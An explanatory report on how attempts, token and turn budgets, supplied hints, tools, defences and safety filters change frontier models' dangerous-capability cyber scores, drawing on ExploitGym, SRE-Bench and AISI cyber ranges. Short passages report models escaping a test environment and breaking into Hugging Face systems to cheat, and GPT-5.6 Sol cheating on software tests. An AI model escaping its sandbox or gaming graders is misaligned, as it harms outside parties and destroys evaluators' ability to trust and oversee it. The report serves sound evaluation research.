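# How hints, time limits, attempts and tool access set dangerous-capability scores

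## What does an evaluator fix before a model can pass or fail?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do a task that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or designing a biological sequence. The evaluator runs it in a simulated or contained setting so that success does no damage. Ordinary benchmarks measure skill at a task. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, a dangerous-capability evaluation should also measure how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a particular harm than the actor's existing tools do.

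Developers run these evaluations on their own models, usually before release. Government institutes also run them, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5.5 before deployment (OpenAI, *Daybreak*, 2026). Developers also bring in outside specialists. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the security company Irregular ran cyber tests and the nonprofit SecureBio ran biological ones. The developer then publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

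OpenAI uses evaluation results to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the company's own policy requires it to strengthen its safeguards. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model can meet that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Ten weeks earlier, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI had placed Sol, Astra's predecessor, below that level, noting that Sol had not produced a complete working attack on two browsers "under the conditions tested".

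The evaluator chooses those conditions, which this report describes using the following terms. A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a short word or part of a word. The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, passes its commands to a computer, returns the output, manages the model's memory and determines when to stop. A turn is one cycle of acting and seeing the result, and an attempt is one independent try from a fresh start. Many security tests are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), in which the model passes by recovering a string, the flag, that the evaluator has hidden. A cyber range is a larger test in which the model attempts an attack of many steps on a simulated network.

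An allowance is anything the evaluator grants or limits that affects success, such as attempts, tokens, turns, time, hints, supplied files and tools. Every evaluation fixes all of these, if only by default.

### ExploitGym, as OpenAI ran it for GPT-6 Astra

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into an exploit, a working attack that runs the attacker's code on someone else's machine. University researchers designed the test, with feedback and model access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic has also used it in its own evaluations, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), so results on it now appear in more than one company's claims.

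OpenAI's version has 869 challenges, of which 502 involve flaws in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 186 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. For each one, the model gets the source code and build materials, the compiled target, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must use these to develop an exploit and run it against a restricted remote machine. The model gets no credit for partial progress. It succeeds only if it retrieves a flag that it could not reach without running code on the target, and if a second AI agent confirms that the exploit used the intended flaw.

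OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the result as a single number, 42.4%, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores correspond to about 368 and 263 challenges.

The original researchers and OpenAI did not run quite the same test.

| Setting | First published run, May 2026 | Run for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 898 | 869 |
| Clock time | Two hours per task | No limit |
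| Other budget | A limit on cost | A cap on tokens |
| Network | Filtered; the model could install routine packages | Offline; no installation during a run |
| Developer's safety filters | Off | Off |
| Credit | Flag plus judge | Flag plus judge |

The 29 missing challenges make little difference. Astra would score 41.0% on the original set if it failed all of them and 44.3% if it solved them all. Other settings can change the result much more.

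**Supplied information.** An attacker normally has to find a flaw before exploiting it, but ExploitGym supplies the flaw. Wang and colleagues made each piece of information removable, and by default they withhold the patch, the later fix that reveals the flaw's root cause. Supplying the patch would presumably raise the score, and removing the triggering input would presumably lower it. FrontierCyber, described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives far less help. The model gets a security objective on current commercial software or hardware, with no planted flaw and no set path. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34. Because the targets differ from ExploitGym's, the difference between scores on the two tests doesn't measure the value of the hint.

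**Defences on the target.** Modern systems have protections that make flaws harder to exploit, such as shuffling where a program sits in memory. Wang and colleagues switched these off for their main run, then repeated the solved tasks with standard protections on. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview fell from 157 successes to 45, and GPT-5.5 from 120 to 21. OpenAI did not specify this setting in its written description of the Astra run. But in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it called a related test, ExploitBench, harder than ExploitGym partly because more protections stay on. This suggests that at least some were off in OpenAI's own ExploitGym runs.

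**Time limits** affect some models more than others. OpenAI removed a six-hour limit for Astra and Sol and reported that this made little difference because both models are fast. But when Wang and colleagues raised the limit for two other models from two hours to six, Mythos Preview kept adding successes with no clear plateau, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 had stopped at roughly 15 successes within half an hour.

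A lower token cap would cut off the long attempts. How much that lowers the score depends on the tasks. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks were solved only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. OpenAI plots Astra's ExploitGym success against output tokens, which is more informative than the single figure.

The original protocol gave one attempt per task, and Wang and colleagues note that more attempts might raise the results. OpenAI doesn't say in its description of the Astra run how many attempts the model had. In another test from the same launch, the model must work out what a program does from the compiled version alone. Astra's score on that test rose from 88.0% with one attempt per task to 99.2% with four.

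**Tools and network.** An offline model cannot look up documentation or download a specialist program, as a real attacker could, but it also cannot download the answers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into systems of the AI company Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. Internet access might therefore raise a model's score either by giving it the resources a real attacker would have or by letting it cheat, and an evaluator could not tell which from the score alone.

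An evaluator must decide whether capturing the flag is enough to pass, or whether the model must also exploit the intended flaw. In the original run, a judge enforced the stricter rule, which left GPT-5.5 with 120 successes instead of 210 and Mythos Preview with 157 instead of 226. In the rejected cases, the model captured the flag without exploiting the intended flaw, often because it found a more convenient one nearby. The strict rule makes sense for comparing models on a fixed task, but the strict count probably understates the danger, because an attacker would not care which flaw worked.

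**Safety filters.** Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on and ordinary prompting. The filters blocked every exploit attempt, 88.2% of them before the model used any tools. The ExploitGym percentages therefore measure what the model can do without those filters, and a customer using the product would get a score close to zero.

### What a low score can mean

The obvious explanation for a failure is that the model cannot do the task. Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym is a fair example, since another five and a half hours barely improved its results.

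A model may also fail because the evaluator stopped it too early. OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, and reported in its launch table that Sol scored 5.5%. It said in a footnote that this figure was an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit. Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures.

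The evaluator may also have denied the model something a real attacker would have. ExploitGym supplies no specialist tools for analysing flaws, and Wang and colleagues say that adding them, or tailoring the instructions to each model, might improve results. OpenAI's experts gave Astra much more when they tested it on a real browser. It had web access, debuggers and up to 64 subordinate agents working in parallel, and it was not restricted to a fixed flaw. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but on a build that turned out to lack some production protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. No one has published the same browser test with those allowances removed one at a time, so it is not known how much each contributed.

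A curve of success against time or tokens partly distinguishes these readings. If the curve is still rising at the cut-off, the model probably needed more time or tokens. If it is flat, more of either will not help, but the model may still be failing because it lacks a tool, and the only way to find out is to supply the tool and rerun the test.

Some failures fit none of these interpretations. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds. Claude Opus 4.7 often gave up early after judging a flaw impossible to exploit. It may have been right in some cases, because the benchmark doesn't have a proven solution for every task. The highest achievable score is therefore unknown and may be well under 100%.

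### What a high score can mean

A high score may mean that the model has the ability being tested and would show it outside the test. It may also mean that the evaluator helped, by supplying the flaw or switching off the defences, or that the result combines several attempts. Marking rules and familiar material can also make a large difference, as ExploitBench shows. OpenAI considers ExploitBench harder than ExploitGym, yet Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. ExploitBench has only 41 flaws, all in V8, combines five attempts on each, and gives credit for intermediate steps.

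OpenAI also suspects that some of the material was in Astra's training data. In one ExploitBench task, the model failed to exploit the target flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to get full control. ExploitGym's judge is meant to reject this kind of success.

A model can also reach the mark by cheating. METR, an outside evaluator, estimates the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by how long they take a human. METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating attempts. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. These were general software tasks, not attacks, but the same problem can arise wherever a program checks the answer.

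### Why these settings are hidden

Developers often publish the settings, but a headline percentage doesn't include them. AISI writes of compute that a single benchmark number "hides a key design choice", and the same is true of the other allowances. OpenAI's launch table lists the removed time limit behind Astra's 42.4% and the turn limit behind Sol's 5.5% in footnotes. OpenAI notes in another footnote that the ExploitGym scores listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable models come from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards.

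Developers sometimes publish a score without the settings that produced it. In June 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.5's ExploitGym score as 25.95%. A month earlier Wang and colleagues had reported 13.4% for the same model (120 successes out of 898). OpenAI did not state a time limit, a token cap or a number of attempts in its June post, so a reader cannot tell which change nearly doubled the score.

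## How much does the number of attempts change the score?

A model that fails a task may succeed if the evaluator lets it start again. How much this raises the score depends on how often the model succeeds in a single attempt. Call that chance p, and suppose that each attempt starts fresh, so earlier results have no influence on later ones. The model then fails once with probability 1 − p, and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is whatever remains:

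1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over all the tasks in a test. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, described three short programming tasks that OpenAI's early coding model Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives these chances of solving each one at least once:

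| Chance per attempt | 4 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 17% | 52.5% | 84.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| Average of the three (35.8%) | 51.5% | 63.1% | 79.8% |

The first few extra attempts raise the chance of success most on the task of medium difficulty. That chance was already high on the easy task, and the hardest task would need 139 attempts to have a 50% chance of being solved at least once.

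Evaluators have allowed very different numbers of attempts (k). *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists the values used in earlier cyber evaluations, including 3 in the original Cybench study, 12 in OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, and 30 in Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a model solves a task on one attempt in ten, its chance of solving it at least once is 27% with 3 attempts, 72% with 12 and 96% with 30.

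### Estimating pass@k from recorded runs

Evaluators don't know p. They have n recorded runs of a task, of which c succeeded. They could make exactly k runs and check whether any worked, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead make more than k runs and work out how often a random selection of k of them would include a success. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Of these selections, C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so the estimate is

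1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a model succeeds in one run out of four, and the evaluator wants pass@2. Four runs make six pairs, three of which contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. With two successes in ten runs, 70 of the 210 possible groups of four contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 70/210, or 66.7%.

Chen and colleagues warn that putting the observed success rate straight into the first formula gives a biased estimate. The estimate is too low on average because this method amounts to putting each run back before drawing the next, so the same failure can count twice. It gives 43.8% in the first example and 59.0% in the second.

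According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the better estimator requires independent runs, and n should be reasonably large relative to k. Chen and colleagues could draw 200 samples per task because each was a short Python function. Long agentic tasks cost far more, and evaluators often make only as many runs as the k they report. The estimate for each task is then 1 if any run succeeded and 0 if none did, so the overall score is steady only when it is averaged over many tasks.

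### Why pass@1 does not determine pass@4

Astra scored 88.0% with one attempt and 99.2% with four on SRE-Bench, which tests reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts spent more than 5,000 hours on the benchmark. They wrote 19 programs from scratch so that none could have been in any model's training data, then compiled them into 262 binaries, about half of which have added protections against analysis. An attempt succeeds only if the model meets all six of a binary's graded objectives. For the scores discussed here, the developers switched off their cyber safeguards, set no budget limit and gave each model four attempts per binary.

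OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the binaries in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. (Spence and colleagues give 55.8% for the first figure, a difference of about one success in 1,048 attempts.) If Sol had a 55.9% chance on every binary, it would have solved 96.2% within four attempts (1 − 0.441^4), which is 27.5 points more than reported.

The reason is visible once the results are split by type of program:

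| Type of program | Binaries | Sol, pass@1 | Sol, pass@4 | Astra, pass@1 | Astra, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | 64 | 94.1% | 100% | 94.5% | 100% |
| File format | 64 | 93.8% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Malware (harmless imitation) | 64 | 20.3% | 48.4% | 88.3% | 100% |
| Game | 64 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 68.4% | 96.9% |
| Firmware | 6 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100% | 100% |

Sol nearly always solved the protocols and file formats, so extra attempts could hardly raise its score on them. It failed all four attempts on 82 binaries, of which 48 were games and 33 were malware. Four attempts are too few to tell whether Sol would solve these rarely or never, because a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would still fail all four 81% of the time.

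Pass@1 alone gives only a range for pass@4. If average pass@1 is 55.9%, pass@4 can be as low as 55.9%, if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, or as high as 96.2%, if every task is equally hard. Three other models on SRE-Bench score within three points of each other on one attempt but differ by up to 10.7 points on four. GPT-5.6 Cyber rises from 56.8% to 72.5%, Sol from 55.8% to 68.7%, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 from 53.9% to 61.8%.

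Astra solved 99.2% of binaries within four attempts, close to the upper limit of 99.98% that it would reach with an equal 88.0% chance on every binary. Most of its failures were therefore on binaries that it solved on another attempt. Spence and colleagues report that Astra solved 191 binaries in all four attempts, 33 in three, 23 in two, 13 in one and 2 in none. From these counts, the estimator gives 95.3% for pass@2 and 98.0% for pass@3, so more than half of the gain from one attempt to four came from the second attempt.

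The 262 binaries are variants of only 19 programs, and a model that understands one version of a game probably understands much of the others. These percentages therefore rest on less independent evidence than 262 unrelated programs would provide.

### Solved once, usually or every time

Astra's score on the same 1,048 attempts depends on how they are counted. It solved 99.2% of the binaries at least once, but its average success rate was 88.0%. It solved 85.5% at least three times out of four, and 72.9% every time. Because it failed at least once on more than a quarter of the binaries, a reader who sees only "99%" might overestimate its reliability. The gap between the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once can be wider on longer tasks. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, for instance, Astra averaged 59% but succeeded at least once on 9 of 10 scenarios.

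Majority vote, or consensus, is another way to use several attempts. The evaluator takes the most common answer and marks only that one. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right and makes five attempts. It gets at least one right 83.2% of the time, but a majority right only 16.3% of the time. At a 70% chance per attempt those figures become 99.8% and 83.7%. Voting thus helps a model that is usually right and can hurt one that is usually wrong, whereas pass@k can only rise with k. (If the wrong answers all differ, the right one can win with less than half the votes.)

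Voting requires answers that an evaluator can compare, such as numbers, but two working exploits for the same flaw may share little code. Partly for this reason, the AISI-led study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used pass@k instead of consensus.

If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability p, it succeeds on all k attempts with probability p^k, which falls quickly as k grows. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of succeeding on all ten attempts. Requiring success on every attempt is a sensible standard for a defence. When OpenAI tested Astra against attackers trying to talk it out of its refusals, it counted the defence as holding against n attacks only if the model gave no unsafe help in any of them. The attacker's pass@n, the probability that at least one of the n attacks works,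 is one minus the probability that the defence holds. A model that resists 99% of independent attacks has a 63% chance of giving way at least once in 100 attacks.

### Several submissions within one attempt

Some evaluators also let a model hand in many answers, called submissions, within a single attempt. The model can still see its earlier work, so it can easily fix a small mistake, but it can also stay stuck on a bad idea that it would have dropped if it had started over.

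The label pass@k sometimes hides this difference. In *CrackMeBench*, another reverse-engineering test, David and Gervais (2026) gave models five minutes and three scored submissions per task and called the result pass@3. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12 main tasks. SRE-Bench's pass@4, by contrast, counts four separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* criticises another misuse, where n in the pass@k formula is the number of test cases run on a single submission instead of the number of attempts.

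McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of extra submissions on scores. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge. Each model made five attempts per task in each of two conditions, with up to 999 submissions per attempt. In the first condition, the software replied only that it had saved the answer. In the second, it gave oracle feedback, reporting whether each submission was correct (or, in medicine, how many points it had earned). Another model ended an attempt early once three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

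The gains below are percentage-point increases from the first submission to the highest level reached. An attempt counts as a success if any of its submissions is right. On HealthBench, which has no single right answer, a submission counts as right if it beats the median score.

| Benchmark | Average gain | Without feedback | With oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 17.3 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
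| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 14.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 14.2 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the exam, it seems to have worked mainly by keeping the models searching. With feedback, 46% of attempts ended because the model kept giving the same answer, compared with 98% without it, and gains continued for about 13 submissions. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, three submissions were enough for 90% of the gain, with or without feedback.

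Oracle feedback can also let a model find the right answer by guessing. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model told that its answer is wrong can work through the remaining options.

The scores in the "without feedback" column are generous because the grader credited the model's best submission, even though the model wasn't told which one was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, which is closer to ordinary use, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

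Extra submissions and attempts also make it more likely that an unreliable grader will accept a wrong answer. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers and its errors are independent, it has a 9.6% chance of accepting at least one of ten bad answers and a 63% chance of accepting at least one of a hundred. McFadyen and colleagues checked the AI grader for Humanity's Last Exam against two stronger models and found one false acceptance among 2,186 wrong submissions. That is far too few to explain their gains, but scores from many attempts deserve suspicion when a test has a weaker grader.

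None of these five benchmarks measures a dangerous capability. The study also drew on two AISI cyber tests, but those always used oracle feedback, so there are no scores without it to compare. The gains on hacking tasks may be larger or smaller than on these benchmarks. Feedback is more realistic for hacking, though, because an attacker can often see whether an exploit has worked.

### One long attempt or several short ones

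Ten attempts normally use ten times as much computing as one, which explains some of the advantage of a high k. McFadyen and colleagues separated the effect of more attempts from the effect of more computing by fixing the total number of tokens and dividing it among one, two, five or ten attempts. At the largest totals they tested, ten short attempts beat one long attempt on every benchmark. The score rose from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench and from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench. The gain was 2.8 points on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

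When the total number of tokens is smaller, one long attempt scores higher than ten short ones. Ten attempts overtook one only when the total reached 5 to 10 million tokens on TerminalBench and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Below that, each short attempt ended before it had got far enough. Question-and-answer tests need far fewer tokens per attempt, and on HealthBench ten attempts overtook one at a total of roughly 23,000 tokens.

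Newer models also gained less from splitting one long attempt into several short ones. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one, although that result comes from only 12 problems.

SRE-Bench allows a rough version of the same comparison on a cyber task. Spence and colleagues ran the OpenAI models at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts, and recorded the average output tokens per attempt. Four Astra attempts at medium effort used about 137,000 tokens in total and solved 90.1% of the binaries, while two at maximum effort used about 139,000 and, by the estimator above, solved 95.3%. The difference was much larger for Sol. Four attempts at high effort used about 284,000 tokens and solved 23.3%, while one at maximum effort used about 242,000 and solved 55.8%. These counts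 leave out input tokens, and effort may change how a model works as well as how long it works. Still, an evaluator with a fixed budget who used it for more attempts at lower effort would have badly underestimated Sol.

Some tasks, such as AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, take a minimum number of tokens to complete, so retries don't help if each attempt is limited to fewer. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would all have failed on that range.

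### When can an attacker retry?

The argument for a high k is that an attacker needs to succeed only once. According to Wei and colleagues, this holds only if the attacker can recognise a success and start again from the same position.

Cyberattacks often meet the first condition, because a file either decrypts or doesn't. Whether they meet the second depends on the target. Someone analysing a program on their own computer can restart as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. Wei and colleagues call environments like the login page stateful, because they retain the effects of earlier actions, and set k to 1 for them.

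Attackers who can restart but can't recognise a success lose much of the benefit of repeated attempts. Chen and colleagues showed this with a version of Codex that solved 37.7% of programming problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem and tests to pick out a correct one, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead picked the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so about five-sixths of the gain depended on having the tests.

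The same question applies to Astra's 99.2% on SRE-Bench. On 69 of the 262 binaries, Astra produced both correct and incorrect solutions, and a private grader identified the correct ones. Spence and colleagues did not test whether Astra, or a person using it, could have chosen correctly without that grader. That probably depends on the task. Someone decoding an unknown file format can check whether the file opens, but a person undoing the effects of malware may not notice what they have missed.

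Checking an answer in biology is usually slow. In several tests in the Astra system card, OpenAI asks the model to predict the results of unpublished laboratory experiments. A person with 100 conflicting predictions and no data would have to run the experiments to find out which was right. For tasks like this, pass@1 or a consensus score measures how much a model helps better than pass@100 does.

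Where attackers can both check and restart, though, pass@k may understate what they can achieve, because it assumes that they learn nothing from failure. Wei and colleagues tested five things an attacker might vary within a fixed computing budget:

- the number of fresh attempts
- the number of turns in each attempt
- the prompt, which the model rewrites after studying its last failure
- the model itself, which the attacker retrains on its own successful runs
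- the agent's workflow, which the model redesigns using results on practice tasks

They used an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on 36 tasks from a hacking contest for high-school students. With 20 turns per attempt, its pass@1 was 0.58. A budget of eight hours on one high-end GPU, costing less than $36, improved on this by more than 40%, to above 0.81. Rewriting the prompt worked best and beat plain repetition. (Each attempt then depends on the one before, so the standard pass@k estimator no longer applies.)

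Part of that improvement comes from the choice of measure, since the baseline is the success rate of a single attempt and the best results allow several. The model is also weak by current standards and the tasks were easy, so $36 might not buy a similar gain with a frontier model on a hardened target. The result does show that an evaluator who only repeats the same prompt misses a cheap improvement that an attacker could easily make.

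Some changes that raise a model's score on a single attempt lower its score when it gets many. When Wei and colleagues retrained their model for ten passes over 33 successful runs, its pass@1 on the practice tasks rose, but its solutions became more alike and its pass@k fell at larger k. Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the setting that controls randomness. For one of their models, a low value was best for pass@1 and a much higher one was best for pass@100. An evaluator who tunes a model for single attempts and then reports pass@k may therefore miss its best performance.

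Having only one try at a target limits attackers less than it seems to. Wei and colleagues point out that attackers can study the target, build a copy and practise on that first. Attackers who don't care which victim they reach also get a first try at every new target. With a 2% chance per target, they could expect about 20 successes from 1,000 targets, unless early failures put the others on guard. Pass@1 is the useful score for these attackers, provided that the evaluator measures it after the same kind of practice.

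## How much does the token or turn budget change the score?

Besides letting a model start again, an evaluator can let each attempt run longer by raising the token budget or the limit on turns. A cumulative success curve shows the effect. For any budget of t tokens, it gives the share of attempts that the model had solved by then:

S(t) = attempts solved within t tokens / all attempts

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. Four succeed, after 1, 4, 12 and 40 million tokens, and one fails after using all 50 million. S(t) is then 20% at 2.5 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 80% at 50 million. If every task gets the same number of attempts, S(t) is pass@1 for a budget of t tokens.

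The evaluator can get all three figures from the 50-million-token runs alone, because a success after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at any budget below that. Shorter runs are not enough to work out the score at a larger budget. This method assumes that the model would have worked the same way with a smaller budget, which may be wrong if the scaffold tells it how many tokens remain.

To test whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues measure its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

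g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log10(2)

g is the number of percentage points the score would gain from a tenfold larger budget if the curve kept the same slope. A model that scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 63% at 50 million has a g of about 10, which is the 3-point gain divided by log10(2), or about 0.301. McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

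Two late successes can be enough to put g above that threshold and make a curve count as "still rising". AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks, as McFadyen and colleagues used it, has 71 tasks with five attempts each, or 355 attempts per model. One success in the second half of the budget gives a g of 0.9, and two give 1.9, so the size of g matters more than whether it exceeds 1. The test also covers only the last doubling of the budget. A model stuck on one step of a long attack may have a flat curve for a while and then start to progress again.

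### How an attempt can outlast the model's memory

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. The smallest window in the study by McFadyen and colleagues was 200,000 tokens, but they allowed up to 30 million tokens per attempt.

Rereading uses much of that budget. At each turn the model normally reads the whole history of the attempt again, and a budget that includes input tokens counts that history every time. With 100,000 tokens of history, 25 turns use 2.5 million tokens even if the model writes almost nothing. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that their models had used about 473,000 tokens by turn 50 and about 16 million by turn 250, both common turn limits on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs. Five times as many turns used 34 times as many tokens, probably because the model had a much longer history to reread in the later turns.

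The history would eventually overflow the context window, so evaluators use context compaction. When the history reaches a set length (130,000 tokens in this study), the software replaces the earlier turns with a summary that the model writes. This makes room for new work and leaves the model less to reread at each turn, but the model may lose a detail it needs later, such as a password it found early on and left out of the summary. A model that writes poor summaries will probably gain less from a large budget, so the measured effect of the token budget depends partly on how well compaction works.

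Token limits and turn limits also favour different models. A model that writes one long script per turn gets more done in 300 turns than a model that types one command at a time. A token limit penalises a model that reasons at length. A score of 20% "within 300 turns" therefore can't be compared with 20% "within 10 million tokens" unless the evaluator recorded both turns and tokens.

### Cyber tasks that models solve late

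Evaluators long kept budgets small because larger ones rarely changed the result. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that many earlier models' performance levelled off quickly as the budget grew. These models failed to keep track of what they had done or could not recover from a failure, so extra tokens mostly added cost.

AISI and Irregular tested whether this still held. Each ran leading models on some of its own private cyber tasks. The models included some released before November 2025 and some released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, with compaction, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, with a method similar to compaction. Both older and newer models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones kept improving for longer as the budget grew. About 8% of AISI's tasks took the models between 10 million and 50 million tokens.

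AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. If that pattern held, gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. AISI's most expensive run at the 50-million limit cost just under $60 (the average was about $10), so a run of 1.25 billion tokens might cost about $1,500 at the same price per token, and an evaluator would have to pay for several such runs on every task.

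AISI says it had enough runs to show the effect but too few to estimate success rates precisely. It also cannot say exactly how much of the improvement came from the scaffold rather than the models, although models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used a large budget.

McFadyen and colleagues later analysed AISI's results for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. By the slope test, all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in budget (the rank correlation between release date and gain was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match).

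They then broke the progress between models into three parts. By their estimates for a task of average difficulty, moving from the oldest model to the newest had these effects:

- The share of tasks that a model solved in at least two attempts rose by 49 percentage points.
- On tasks that a model could solve, its success rate per attempt rose by 22 points.
- On those same tasks, it needed about a quarter as many output tokens.

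Newer models need fewer tokens for the tasks that older models could already do, so a low cap constrains them less on those tasks. But they can also solve harder tasks, many of which need more tokens than the cap allows. On this suite the second effect was stronger, so a low cap hid more of what the newer models could do.

Harder tasks need more tokens partly because they involve more work, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared the time a skilled human would need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task took billions.

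Those round figures don't fit easily with AISI's description of the relationship as a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens grew with human time at an exponent of 1, a task 60 times as long would need 60 times as many tokens, but going from thousands to millions is roughly a thousandfold increase. The figures fit the exponent better if it describes how human time grows with tokens. Results also varied widely around the trend, and AISI expects the minimum number of tokens to change as models become more efficient.

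### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The design of the range helps explain the 30-million-token minimum on The Last Ones. The model must complete 32 steps in a simulated company network, from exploring it to taking it over, and each step depends on earlier ones.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete solution of the range. With 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. Counting only complete solutions would have given Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that failed at the first step.

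Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, a second range based on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved after more development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With samples this small, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. A model with a 45% chance of success per attempt would succeed three times or fewer in ten attempts 27% of the time, and six times or more 26% of the time. However, the newer checkpoint's success on a second range, Cooling Tower, makes a real improvement more likely.

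The average curves are also based on fewer runs at high token budgets. For three of the older models, AISI made 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. If those 5 happened to go well or badly, the curve could bend at 10 million tokens for that reason alone.

It is less clear whether 100 million tokens was enough. AISI found that the first Mythos Preview checkpoint was still progressing at that limit, and expected it to do better with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues applied their slope test to the newer checkpoint and found that its curve had flattened at a high average, though short of full completion. The curve for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also flattened, but near the bottom. Because the slope was about the same for a model that had completed most of the range and one that could barely start it, a flat curve has to be interpreted together with the score at which it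 flattened.

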